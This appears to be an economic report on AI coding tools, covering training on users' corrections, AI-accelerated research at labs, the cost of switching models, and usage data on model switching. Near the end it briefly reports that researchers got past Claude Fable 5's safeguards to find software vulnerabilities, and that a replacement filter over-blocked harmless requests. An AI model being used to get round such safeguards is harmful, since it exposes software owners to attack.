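Tencent, the Chinese internet company, has published unusually detailed results from CodeBuddy, a tool that suggests code as programmers type. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes training the tool's model on the code programmers ended up writing. Each suggestion fills a gap between the code above the cursor and the code below it. The system waits until the programmer moves on to something else, then records the code that now fills the gap. A larger model trims this code to a length a person could check in seconds, and filters remove faulty or unsafe samples. The team then trains the suggestion model to produce the final code straight away.

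Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, so what the model learned from Tencent's programmers also helped other users. The share of all code that came from the tool rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Part of the improvement in acceptance may therefore have come from withholding suggestions that programmers were likely to reject, which the team also trained the model to do. In a separate test on Python code, quality kept rising as the team increased the training set from 30,000 samples to 200,000.

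Dong and colleagues call such data a strategic moat, but it seems to offer little protection against rivals. Their main training set had only 50,000 samples. CodeBuddy had more than 10,000 daily users who made an average of 273 requests each, or at least 2.7 million a day. Even if filtering discarded 99% of those requests, two days of traffic would supply enough samples. A rival with 1,000 programmers on its own staff could collect as much in about three weeks. Larger models and longer tasks may need far more data, but longer tasks also make it harder to tell which of an agent's many steps the user was correcting.

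Tencent's team also started from another company's model, DeepSeek-Coder. Because Tencent ran the tool, it got the users' corrections and DeepSeek didn't. Labs that sell their models through an API have the same problem. The help-desk company can see whether an employee used the model's summary of a complaint or rewrote it, but the lab can't. This gives labs a reason to sell their own coding agents, where they can observe what programmers do after the model responds.

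Even when a lab can see the corrections, its terms may rule out training on them. OpenAI stopped training on API customers' data by default in March 2023, and Anthropic's commercial terms also excluded customers' content from training. Google made a similar promise to paying users of its Gemini API but not to those on the free tier. The rules for consumer accounts were looser. In autumn 2025 Anthropic began training on the chats and coding sessions of individual subscribers who left a setting switched on, and ChatGPT's consumer users also had to opt out to keep their chats from being used for training.

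Labs can change such terms, but companies that send them confidential code have good reason to object. Mowshowitz mentions data-retention issues with Claude Fable in explaining Anthropic's weak third quarter. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, so its highest-paying customers probably contribute the least training data.

### Coding agents that speed up the lab's own research

A lab can also use its coding agents to help develop the next model by writing training software and running experiments. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Anthropic warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

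Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Research output does not rise in proportion to code, and in July METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimated how much research might have sped up. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, one standard formula gives a speed-up of 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.8 times. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the result is between 2.3 and 2.7 times. METR thought even this could be too high, because AI may write longer programs than people do for the same job, and some of them are barely useful.

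Asking people how much AI helps them isn't much better. In METR's survey of May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times, and METR doubted even those. METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

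For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks with internal data on models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power couldn't explain the change. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

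The twofold figure is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. It falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included, perhaps because some of Anthropic's rapid progress was catching up with them. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The redactions suggest that Anthropic sees its research methods as an advantage worth protecting.

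Doubling the pace of progress would take much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons backwards from the result:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve roughly two to three times as fast.
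2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more. Cotra settles on a speed-up in labour of about ten times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

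METR's July estimate fits badly with this. On Cotra's assumptions, a 2.8-fold speed-up in labour would make algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress perhaps 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic's agents may have improved greatly in the months between the two estimates, but the twofold estimate may also be too high.

OpenAI measures different things. In September it announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures. OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. By November the agents could finish, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting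 two to four hours. They also handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. These figures don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic gets more out of its agents.

### Whether this research needs outside developers

A lab could use an unreleased model for its own research without selling anything. The acceleration in AI progress is clearest in models that outside developers can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Including Anthropic's internal models makes that view hard to maintain and gives an estimate of about 1.9 times the earlier pace. Serving customers may even slow research, because a chip that is answering their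 requests can't run an experiment.

Revenue from developers helps pay for research, which is expensive. Udinmwen reports that some top researchers at OpenAI run up $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents. A hundred people working at that rate every day would cost about $840 million a year. Developers also try the agents on many more kinds of software than a lab has in-house, and their complaints expose faults that its own engineers might miss. Google could manage without this revenue and feedback more easily than Anthropic could, because it has advertising profits and a very large engineering staff.

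Hashim and colleagues think California might consider limiting the percentage of computing power that labs use for research and development. Customers would then become more important, because each developer a lab won would raise the amount of research it was allowed to do. Under a hypothetical cap of 30%, a lab whose customers used 70 units of computing power could use 30 for research, while a lab whose customers used 7 could use only 3.

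## What it costs a developer to change models

A lab can collect payments from a developer and learn from the developer's usage only as long as the developer stays. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, trace switching costs to investments that a customer makes for one seller and would have to repeat for another. Developers invest in the prompts, tests and software that surround a model, and redoing that work for another model can take anywhere from minutes to months.

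### Moving a small application

To move the help-desk program to another lab's model, a developer opens an account and changes the address, key and model name in the API call. Some models reject settings that others accept, such as the one controlling how much answers vary, so the developer may need to change those too. If the new summaries are too long or in the wrong format, the developer rewrites the prompt. Tools connected through MCP can stay as they are, though their descriptions may need rewording. Finally, the developer runs old complaints through the new model and checks the results.

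*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) measured how much code switching models involves, using 3,931 changes to public GitHub projects. The developers were leaving models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has since shut down.

| Type of application | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agents and tools | 5 | 63 |
| Search over stored documents | 7 | 155 |
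| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuned models, which a developer has trained further on its own examples, take the most work to replace because the extra training doesn't carry over to a new model. The row for fine-tuned models is based on only 62 cases. When two people checked a sample by hand, the medians for the three heavier types ranged from 224 to 411 lines, so the gap between simple and complex applications is more reliable than the exact numbers.

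These figures probably understate the work of changing labs, since only about 8% of the moves went to a different provider. They also leave out time spent on testing, though many developers seem to have skipped it. Only 4.5% of the descriptions attached to the changes mention an evaluation or test suite. Without testing, faults can go unnoticed. One program in the sample, which identified dog breeds, answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model shut down, because its error handling hid the failure.

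### The same prompt on a different model

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 test questions 50 times each, changing only the model's name. They counted a question as changed if its success rate differed between two models by at least 20 percentage points and by more than chance could explain. Between 12% and 24% of questions changed, depending on the subject and the pair of models. When they shuffled the answers between models to see how many changes chance would produce, they found almost none.

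Average scores hid much of this. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on hard mathematics rose by 7.3 points, but the newer model did reliably worse on 6% of the questions. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 under marking that allowed small differences in format. A person reading a summary would ignore such differences, but a program that expects an exact format might fail.

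Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, so results on an easy job like summarising complaints should change less when a developer changes models. Results might change more when the developer moves to a different lab's model.

Studies differ on how much performance drops when a developer reuses a prompt on a new model, but they use different baselines. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reused prompt often does substantially worse than one optimised for the new model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that moving tuned prompts among 11 models lowered accuracy by only 1.4% on average, compared with the new model's ordinary performance. Neither comparison measures whether the new model, given the old prompt, does at least as well as the old model did, which is what a developer mostly wants to know.

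*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of replacements for Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement, in a Verint question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Two of OpenAI's open-weight models were ruled out because they couldn't keep to the required output format. Of the nine replacements that could, six answered more accurately than Haiku. The team also tried adapting the prompt to the remaining candidates. The paper discusses the results for one of them, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, on which neither hand-edited prompts nor those produced by automatic tools clearly beat the original.

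Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues at Amazon (2026) also found, in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, that task descriptions moved well between models, but output format rules and each provider's conventions needed adapting. On Amazon's Nova Lite, a prompt carried over unchanged scored 75.1% at extracting product details from text. A version adapted by an expert scored 76.6%, and one adapted automatically scored 76.5% with far less manual work.

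### What a large company has to redo

Verint did much of its work before testing any model. It vetted the candidates for bias, privacy, licensing, cost and availability in six regions, which ruled out many. No finalist both covered every region and could process files at an acceptable price, so the company replaced one model with two. It has more than a dozen products that use AI models, and forced replacements come about every 12 months. The help-desk company might settle the same questions in an afternoon by reading the new lab's terms.

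Applications that chain many model calls are harder to switch to a new model, whatever the size of the firm. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes Tursio, a search product for company databases that makes an average of 33 model calls per question. If each call had an independent 1% chance of failing, about 28% of questions would involve at least one failed call.

Tursio's old prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k but only 98% on GPT-4.1, which followed instructions more literally and stopped inferring instructions the prompts left out. GPT-4.1 passed every test after engineers rewrote the prompts, some of which grew from a few lines to a page. The first migration took a couple of months, but the company expects later ones to take a couple of weeks because it now has a standard procedure and 110 test questions drawn from customers' use.

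How well a model performs in an agent also depends on the harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and memory. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses and found that no harness was consistently best. OpenCode, which works with many labs' models, trailed by 8 to 9 points on one model and led by 14 on another. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that the best harness for Claude or GPT also changes with the task. A company that changes the model in a working agent therefore has to test the new model and harness together, even if each did well separately.

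Losing cached prompts is a smaller cost. Labs can store the processed form of a long prompt and charge less when a customer reuses it, but the stored form works with only one model. A developer who switches has to pay full price once for the new model to process each prompt.

Staff also have to relearn how to write prompts. In an experiment with image generators, *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) attributes nearly half of the gain from a better model to users writing better prompts for it. Automatically rewriting their prompts cut the benefit by 58%. Programming is a different task, but a bank with thousands of engineers will probably not see some of the gain from a new model until they have adapted to it.

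### How long a move takes to pay for itself

Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a month on one lab's model and a rival offers an equally good one for 20% less. Switching saves $20,000 a month. A migration that costs $120,000 pays for itself in six months, and one that costs $15,000 does so in about three weeks.

This assumes that the rival stays cheaper, which is a strong assumption when the lead keeps changing. Suppose instead that two labs take turns being 20% cheaper. A developer who follows the cheaper lab saves money over staying only while the original supplier is more expensive, and has to switch twice, once to the rival and once back.

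| Length of each lead | Saving per round trip | Net of two $120,000 moves | Net of two $15,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $240,000 | $0 | $210,000 |
| 4 months | $80,000 | −$160,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 months | $40,000 | −$200,000 | $10,000 |

If each switch costs $120,000, the firm should switch only if leads last more than a year. Frequent changes of leader discourage it from switching at all, because its current supplier will soon catch up. If each switch costs $15,000, the firm switches once a year when leads last 12 months and six times a year when they last two months. Following the leader at this cost stops being worthwhile only when leads last less than about six weeks.

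The 20% saving also has to hold for the cost of a finished task. A model that costs 20% less per token but uses 25% more tokens to do the same work saves nothing. Liu and Han also found that running the same model could cost three or four times as much in one harness as in another.

When a lab retires a model, its customers have to move anyway, so switching to a rival adds less to their costs. If moving to the same lab's next model would cost a firm $100,000, a $120,000 move to the rival costs only $20,000 extra, which the firm recovers in a month. Most of the developers Kim studied still stayed with their lab, perhaps because moving to its next model was easiest for a small project.

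### Discounts first, higher prices later

A supplier that knows its customers can't easily leave has a reason to charge them more. In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods, and neither can promise its second-period price in advance. Serving the customer costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and changing supplier costs the customer s.

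In the second period the rival will sell at c₂, but switching would bring the customer's total to c₂ + s, so the current supplier can charge just under that. Both firms anticipate this profit and compete for it in the first period, which pushes the first price down to c₁ − s. With costs of $60,000 in each period and a switching cost of $15,000, the customer pays $45,000 and then $75,000. The total is $120,000, the same as if switching were free.

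In this model, switching costs change when the customer pays but leave the customer no worse off. Farrell and Klemperer don't think real markets work this way. Under the model, a switching cost of $120,000 would make the first price minus $60,000, and a firm that paid people to sign up would attract many who never meant to stay. A large seller that has to charge old and new customers the same price tends to keep it high and let smaller rivals win the new ones. On balance, Farrell and Klemperer expect switching costs to raise prices. They add that a supplier can exploit tied customers by giving them lower quality.

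Introductory bargains are easy to find in AI. In early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered maintainers of popular open-source projects six free months of a $200-a-month plan (Willison, 2026, *Codex for Open Source*). OpenAI also gave business customers up to $500 in Codex credit per workspace, which The Decoder interprets as a bet on later lock-in (*OpenAI shifts to usage-based pricing for Codex in ChatGPT Business plans*).

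The later price rises are harder to identify. In May 2026 Anthropic put subscribers' use of outside harnesses on a separate credit meter, and some of them complained loudly. Anthropic could have been taking advantage of customers who would find it hard to switch, but Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) attributes the change to a shortage of computing power, which seems at least as likely. A lab also can't count on charging more in the second period if a better rival model may arrive first. If it expects to keep only half of its new customers, the discount in the example falls from $15,000 to $7,500.

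Customers can use switching to bargain. Farrell and Klemperer point out that a buyer who has learned to use a second supplier has a better alternative in every later negotiation. Many firms that pay both OpenAI and Anthropic are in this position because they have already done some of the contract and security work for each.

### What makes moving easier or harder

Many suppliers accept requests written in OpenAI's format, and an aggregator lets a developer change labs by changing the model's name. This removes the easiest part of the work, but the developer still has to deal with the prompts and tests. Kim credits such layers with making migrations smaller, but code that already had a layer needed a median of 20 new lines, compared with 8 for code that didn't. Projects that use a layer are probably larger to begin with, which could explain the difference.

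A model-neutral harness lets a team keep its tools and working habits when the model changes. Labs still have some advantage, because developers of some models, including Claude, reportedly train them for particular harnesses (*Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, 2026). Shared file formats help when the team also changes harnesses. Skills move directly from Claude Code to Codex, but definitions of subagents, the helpers to which an agent delegates work, need converting to a different format (Vaughan, *The /import Expansion in v0.145*, 2026).

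Coding agents can do much of the rewriting. In Kim's data, 43% of the changes name an AI assistant as co-author. If agents keep improving at this, a migration like the $120,000 one may cost closer to $15,000, although security reviews and contracts will still take people's time.

Stored memory can make switching models harder. An agent that a company has used for a year may hold thousands of notes on the company's customers and preferences. Notes kept as plain text transfer fairly well. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) compared agents that had the same saved state but ran on different models. In two of three pairs of models, the agents differed by 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points in how often they followed their rules. Some systems instead store what they learn about each user as numbers fitted to one model, and *Don't Start Over* (2026) describes how these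 numbers become incompatible when the model changes.

The developer also has to be able to get the memory out. With a managed agent, the lab runs the harness and keeps the files and history on its own servers, so a developer who leaves has to rebuild all of that elsewhere. When OpenAI shut down its Assistants API, which stored conversations for developers this way, in August 2026, its users had to rewrite code, while other developers only had to change a model's name. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* argues that Anthropic needs to create switching costs by becoming part of how its customers operate. Managed agents are an obvious way for it to do that.

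Volume commitments tie customers to a lab by contract. If the firm in the example had promised its current lab at least $50,000 a month in return for a discount, it could usefully move only half of its work. It would save $10,000 a month, so the $120,000 migration would take a year to pay off.

### OpenAI's offer to Claude Code customers

On 13 May 2026 OpenAI offered two free months of Codex to companies that signed up within 30 days. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic Coding War* (2026), the offer covered only users who weren't already on a ChatGPT business plan. If such an offer covered the example firm's whole bill, the firm would recover the $120,000 cost of migrating in about five weeks instead of six months.

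OpenAI combined the discount with a tool that reduced the work of switching. According to OpenAI's *Migrate to Codex*, Codex looks for another agent's setup on the user's computer and imports its instructions, settings, skills, MCP connections and last 30 days of sessions. It can then open a new session to help with whatever didn't convert. Users still have to check permissions, logins and any small programs the old agent ran automatically. In July, OpenAI extended the import command in Codex's command-line version to cover Cursor, a rival coding tool, according to AgentPedia's *Codex CLI 0.145 upgrade migration guide* (2026).

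ProPakistani's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Locked in a Freebie War* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded in less than an hour by raising Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. It first set the increase to end on 13 July and later extended it to 19 July. This cut the price per unit of use by a third for subscribers who used up the limit every week, but made no difference to those who never reached it.

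The increase also excluded companies whose seats are billed by usage, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). Businesses billed by usage supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in that half-year, so the company defended its subscriptions without cutting prices on most of its sales.

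## What usage records show about switching

OpenAI's offer of two free months of Codex made it cheaper for some companies to leave Claude Code, but the offer isn't evidence of how many left. The most detailed public evidence on switching comes from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models through one API and logs which model handles each request. If developers stay with one model even on OpenRouter, the trouble of setting up a new API can't be the reason.

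### Three releases in early 2025

OpenRouter publishes a daily token count for each model. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) uses the counts for 296 models from 11 January to 11 April 2025 to examine how usage of likely rivals changed when an important new model arrived.

Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, on 5 February. Anthropic followed on 24 February with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it promoted for programming. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March, at first as a free test version with usage limits. All three models gained users quickly, but the growth levelled off within a few weeks.

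Claude 3.7 Sonnet took traffic mainly from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose usage fell as developers adopted the new model. Usage of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama showed no obvious change. Neither Gemini release coincided with a clear fall in traffic to any competing model, which Fradkin takes as a sign that the Gemini models expanded the market.

That interpretation may be too generous to Gemini, because OpenRouter was growing so fast. Its traffic rose from around 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion in those three months, or about 13% a week. A rival that lost 10% of its traffic to Gemini in one week, while the rest grew with the platform, would still have ended the week about 2% up. Only a large and sudden loss, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, would stand out on a chart of daily totals.

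Some of Gemini's users may also have switched from a direct account with another lab, but on OpenRouter they would look like new demand. Fradkin acknowledges that the method assumes releases don't draw people onto the platform or away from it.

### A year of changing leaders

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the OpenRouter record to December 2025. In December, the ten leading models handled about 60% of traffic. The same ten had handled about 30% in September, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of any lab at some point in the year.

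Later releases fit the earlier pattern. Claude 4 Sonnet took traffic from Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost one for one, although many developers kept using the older model. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a huge share within a week of its launch in August, yet Claude 4 Sonnet's traffic stayed on its previous trend. Much of the Grok model's traffic may have been work that nobody would have paid for, because the model was free in Roo Code, a popular coding tool.

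Demirer and colleagues also had records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, showing each firm's daily use from July 2023 to June 2025. Azure probably has more large, established customers than OpenRouter. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of firms using each of the two most popular existing models immediately dropped steeply. Some of the drop could come from new customers who started with GPT-4o, but such a sudden change suggests that many existing customers switched too.

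### Several models, but one main one

The share of firms on Azure that used more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms put more than 90% of their use into a single model, but a substantial minority put at least 15% into a second. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms using several models are experimenting.

A firm can rely on one model at a time and still change it often, so such concentrated use can coexist with the rapid turnover on OpenRouter. Suppose every firm uses a single model and replaces it every four months. No firm is multi-homing on any given day, but each uses at least three models over a year. A version that once had the whole market would have none of it four months later.

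Monthly records can also make switching look like multi-homing. A firm that changes models on the 15th appears in that month's records as a user of both models. If a quarter of firms switch each month, a quarter will seem to multi-home even if they use both models only during the switch.

However, a firm that moved mid-month would split its use roughly in half. The 90% figure therefore suggests that most multi-model firms were doing something else in June 2025, such as testing a possible replacement or keeping a second model for a small job. Researchers could tell these apart by checking whether each firm's minor model becomes its main one the next month.

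OpenRouter data provide some direct evidence that users replace their models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that old versions lose share within the applications that use them. Overall turnover would be weaker evidence, because new applications could displace old ones without any application changing its model.

The Azure figures are weak evidence about switching between labs. Azure didn't sell Anthropic's or Google's models in that period, and the only widely used models it sold were OpenAI's. The figures would count two versions of GPT as separate models, but they would count a firm that used GPT-4o through Azure and Claude through Amazon as using only one.

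*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) provides a better measure of multi-homing between suppliers, using OpenRouter's records of individual accounts from January 2024 to April 2026. The average account used more than five models, and 70% of accounts used at least two providers. However, these totals seem to cover each account's whole history, so they include people who switched from one lab to another and never used both at once.

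Fradkin's evidence on applications has a similar problem. Users of two coding tools, Cline and Roo Code, ran a mix of Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and other models. But users can choose their own model, so a tool can have a varied mix even if each user is loyal to a single lab.

In the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a version of the Azure paper that uses OpenRouter data. Its abstract repeats the findings on turnover and on different models leading in different uses, but doesn't mention Azure or multi-homing. The Azure results are best treated as describing mid-2025, before the surge in agent traffic that followed Claude Opus 4.5.

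### How long users stay with a model

The largest study of whether users stay with a model is *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at OpenRouter and the venture firm a16z. They used records covering more than 100 trillion tokens. They grouped a model's users by the month they started using it, then counted how many were active in each later month.

Most groups of new users shrank quickly, with a few exceptions. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active five months later, as were about 40% of those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. Later groups kept substantially fewer of their users. For GPT-4o mini, only the group that started at its launch in July 2024 lasted.

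Aubakirova and colleagues describe a "glass slipper" effect. Some developers have a job that no existing model can do. When a new model can do it, they build their product around that model and have little reason to leave, even after others catch up. A lab would then have only a short time to win such developers before other models can do the job too.

People who try a model in its first month may also stay longer because they differ from those who come later. Many are probably heavy users who already had work running on the lab's previous model, and they might stay longer with any model they chose. A fairer test would follow the same people across releases. If the developers who stayed with Claude 4 Sonnet had left earlier models quickly, that would favour the glass-slipper explanation.

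The study's measure of retention is also generous, since it counts people who come back after months away. Some groups of DeepSeek users shrank and then partly recovered. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these users tried the alternatives and decided DeepSeek suited them better. That may well be true, but users who can leave and return so easily aren't locked in.

Heavy use didn't guarantee that a model would keep its users. Gemini 2.0 Flash was among OpenRouter's most used models in early 2025, but every group of its users shrank quickly.

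OpenRouter sells access to many models, so a finding of high turnover suits its business better than a finding that some users stay put. A bigger problem may be that OpenRouter can't see where departing users go. It charges 5.5% when customers buy credits, so a firm that spends $100,000 a month on one lab's model could save about $5,500 a month by buying from the lab directly. OpenRouter would then record a lost user just as the firm became more committed to the model.

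### Quality, brand, integration and inertia

In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost more than twice as much per input token as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude also scored lower on a coding benchmark, with 60.4% without extended reasoning against Gemini's 72.9%. Programmers using Cline and Roo Code still chose Claude most often. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had a stronger brand, better integration with coding tools, or qualities the benchmark did not measure.

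Differences in quality explain much of the pattern, because the leading model depends on the task. Demirer and colleagues found that Google's models led in just over half of 12 usage categories in late 2025, while Claude had led in programming until Grok Code Fast 1 arrived. Programmers moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, 4 and 4.5 soon after each release, while people using models for trivia and marketing were slower to adopt the newest Gemini. This is roughly what one would expect if people switch when a better model makes a difference to their work, since programmers are more likely to notice an improvement than people who ask easy questions.

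Rapid adoption doesn't prove that a new model helps. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) compared the pull requests (proposed code changes) of 1,208 developers in the weeks before and after they moved to a newer Claude model at one of five releases in 2026. The share added to the project within seven days changed by −0.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.9 to +0.2).

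The acceptance rate had little room to improve, since about 95% of changes were already accepted. In a related sample, 95% of pull requests were merged by the people who wrote them, so acceptance is weak evidence of quality. Hua's result doesn't show whether the new models saved time, but it does suggest that some developers upgrade because a model is new or scores well, without getting visibly more work accepted.

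Developers don't seem to need a familiar brand to adopt a model quickly. Before OpenAI released GPT-4.1, it tested a version on OpenRouter as Optimus Alpha, without OpenAI's name. Programmers still made substantial use of it through Cline and Roo Code. But Optimus Alpha was free, so brand may still matter when people have to pay.

Integration could explain why Claude users mostly moved to the next Claude. Prompts and harnesses tuned for one version probably need less work on its successor than on a rival's model. Most of the developers in Kim's GitHub study stayed with their lab too. But brand or quality could also explain why developers stay, because someone who prefers Claude for programming, for whatever reason, will probably want a better Claude.

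Many developers stayed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet even though Claude 4 Sonnet had the same price, so saving money can't explain their choice. Some may have stayed out of inertia, which would keep people on an old version even when its replacement is better. Others may have needed the older model for tasks the newer one did worse, a problem Xu and Wu measured in OpenAI's models.

A coding tool could separate some of these explanations by hiding the models' names from a random half of its users. If users who saw the names chose Claude more often, the difference would measure the effect of its brand. Any preference for Claude among users who didn't see the names would have to come from quality or integration. Running the same test in several harnesses would help separate quality from integration.

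### Large firms and other missing users

Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI tokens. Its customers are disproportionately young companies and application developers, and programming made up nearly half of recent use in Demirer and colleagues' data. The records leave out large firms with direct contracts and people who use the labs' own products, such as ChatGPT.

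*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* suggests that these two missing groups switch models at different speeds. Labs usually change the default model in their own consumer products on release day, so old versions probably disappear there at least as fast as on OpenRouter. Large companies that have tested and approved an integration are likely to switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers.

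*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites survey figures showing that only 11% of enterprise teams changed model provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. It concludes that enterprises tend to add labs without dropping the ones they have.

Market shares can move a lot while few teams change provider if total spending is growing quickly. By Menlo Ventures' estimates, enterprise spending on model APIs rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year, while OpenAI's share fell from 34% to 25%. Multiplying the totals by these shares gives OpenAI about $1.2 billion at the start of the year and $2.1 billion by the middle, a rise of roughly three quarters.

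This calculation is rough because the mid-2025 share measures usage, not spending. Still, it shows how a lab can lose the lead without losing many customers if most new projects go to its rivals. The same thing has happened on OpenRouter. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American labs had only 23% of its traffic, although their total use was still growing, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

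### When developers lost Claude Fable

In June 2026, a US government order forced developers off a leading model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, offered to selected partners. On 12 June, the company received an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would shut off both models for all customers and keep its other models running.

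Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that several less capable models could find the same ones. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) confirms that access returned on 1 July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited slightly longer.

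Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable during its first three days. Anthropic's Claude Code can add a line to a pull request showing which Claude model helped.

| | Before release | First three days | Suspension | After return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Claude-labelled pull requests naming Fable | – | 82.3% | 0.9% | 26.9% |
| Share of all pull requests with a Claude label | 6.7% | 16.5% | 6.7% | 8.1% |
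| Pull requests per developer per day | 4.8 | – | 5.0 | 5.2 |

During the suspension, 74.6% of the Claude-labelled pull requests named Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model still available. Most of the visible work therefore stayed with Anthropic. That isn't very surprising, because developers could keep using the same account, harness and prompts.

Hua's data don't show whether rivals gained. About 93% of the developers' pull requests during the suspension had no Claude label. Developers could have written these using Codex, using Claude with the label turned off, or without AI. The labelled share returned to its level before Fable, so there is no sign of a large move away from Claude. But a modest move to OpenAI would be hard to detect.

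Fable's weak recovery could have causes other than developers having grown used to Opus 4.8. When Fable returned, subscribers could at first use only half of their weekly allowance on it. The new filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often and passed them to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic had just released another model, Sonnet 5. Labelling also accounts for part of the fall in Fable's share. About a third of the pull requests after its return had a Claude label that named no model, mostly because of one developer's custom setting. Excluding these pull requests, Fable's share is about 41%.

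Developers may also have had little reason to return quickly. Fable scored about 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on a leading coding benchmark, but access to it raised the share of changes accepted within a week by only an estimated 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3).

The episode is a weak test of lock-in, because nobody could have built much around a model that had been available for three days. Losing a model after a year of use, or losing all of a lab's models at once, would be a much stronger test. OpenRouter's daily counts for June 2026 could still help show where Fable's users went. OpenRouter customers can reach rival labs through the same account, so a jump in traffic to OpenAI's models well above their usual growth on 13 June would suggest that some Fable users had switched.

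## Who controls developers' access to models

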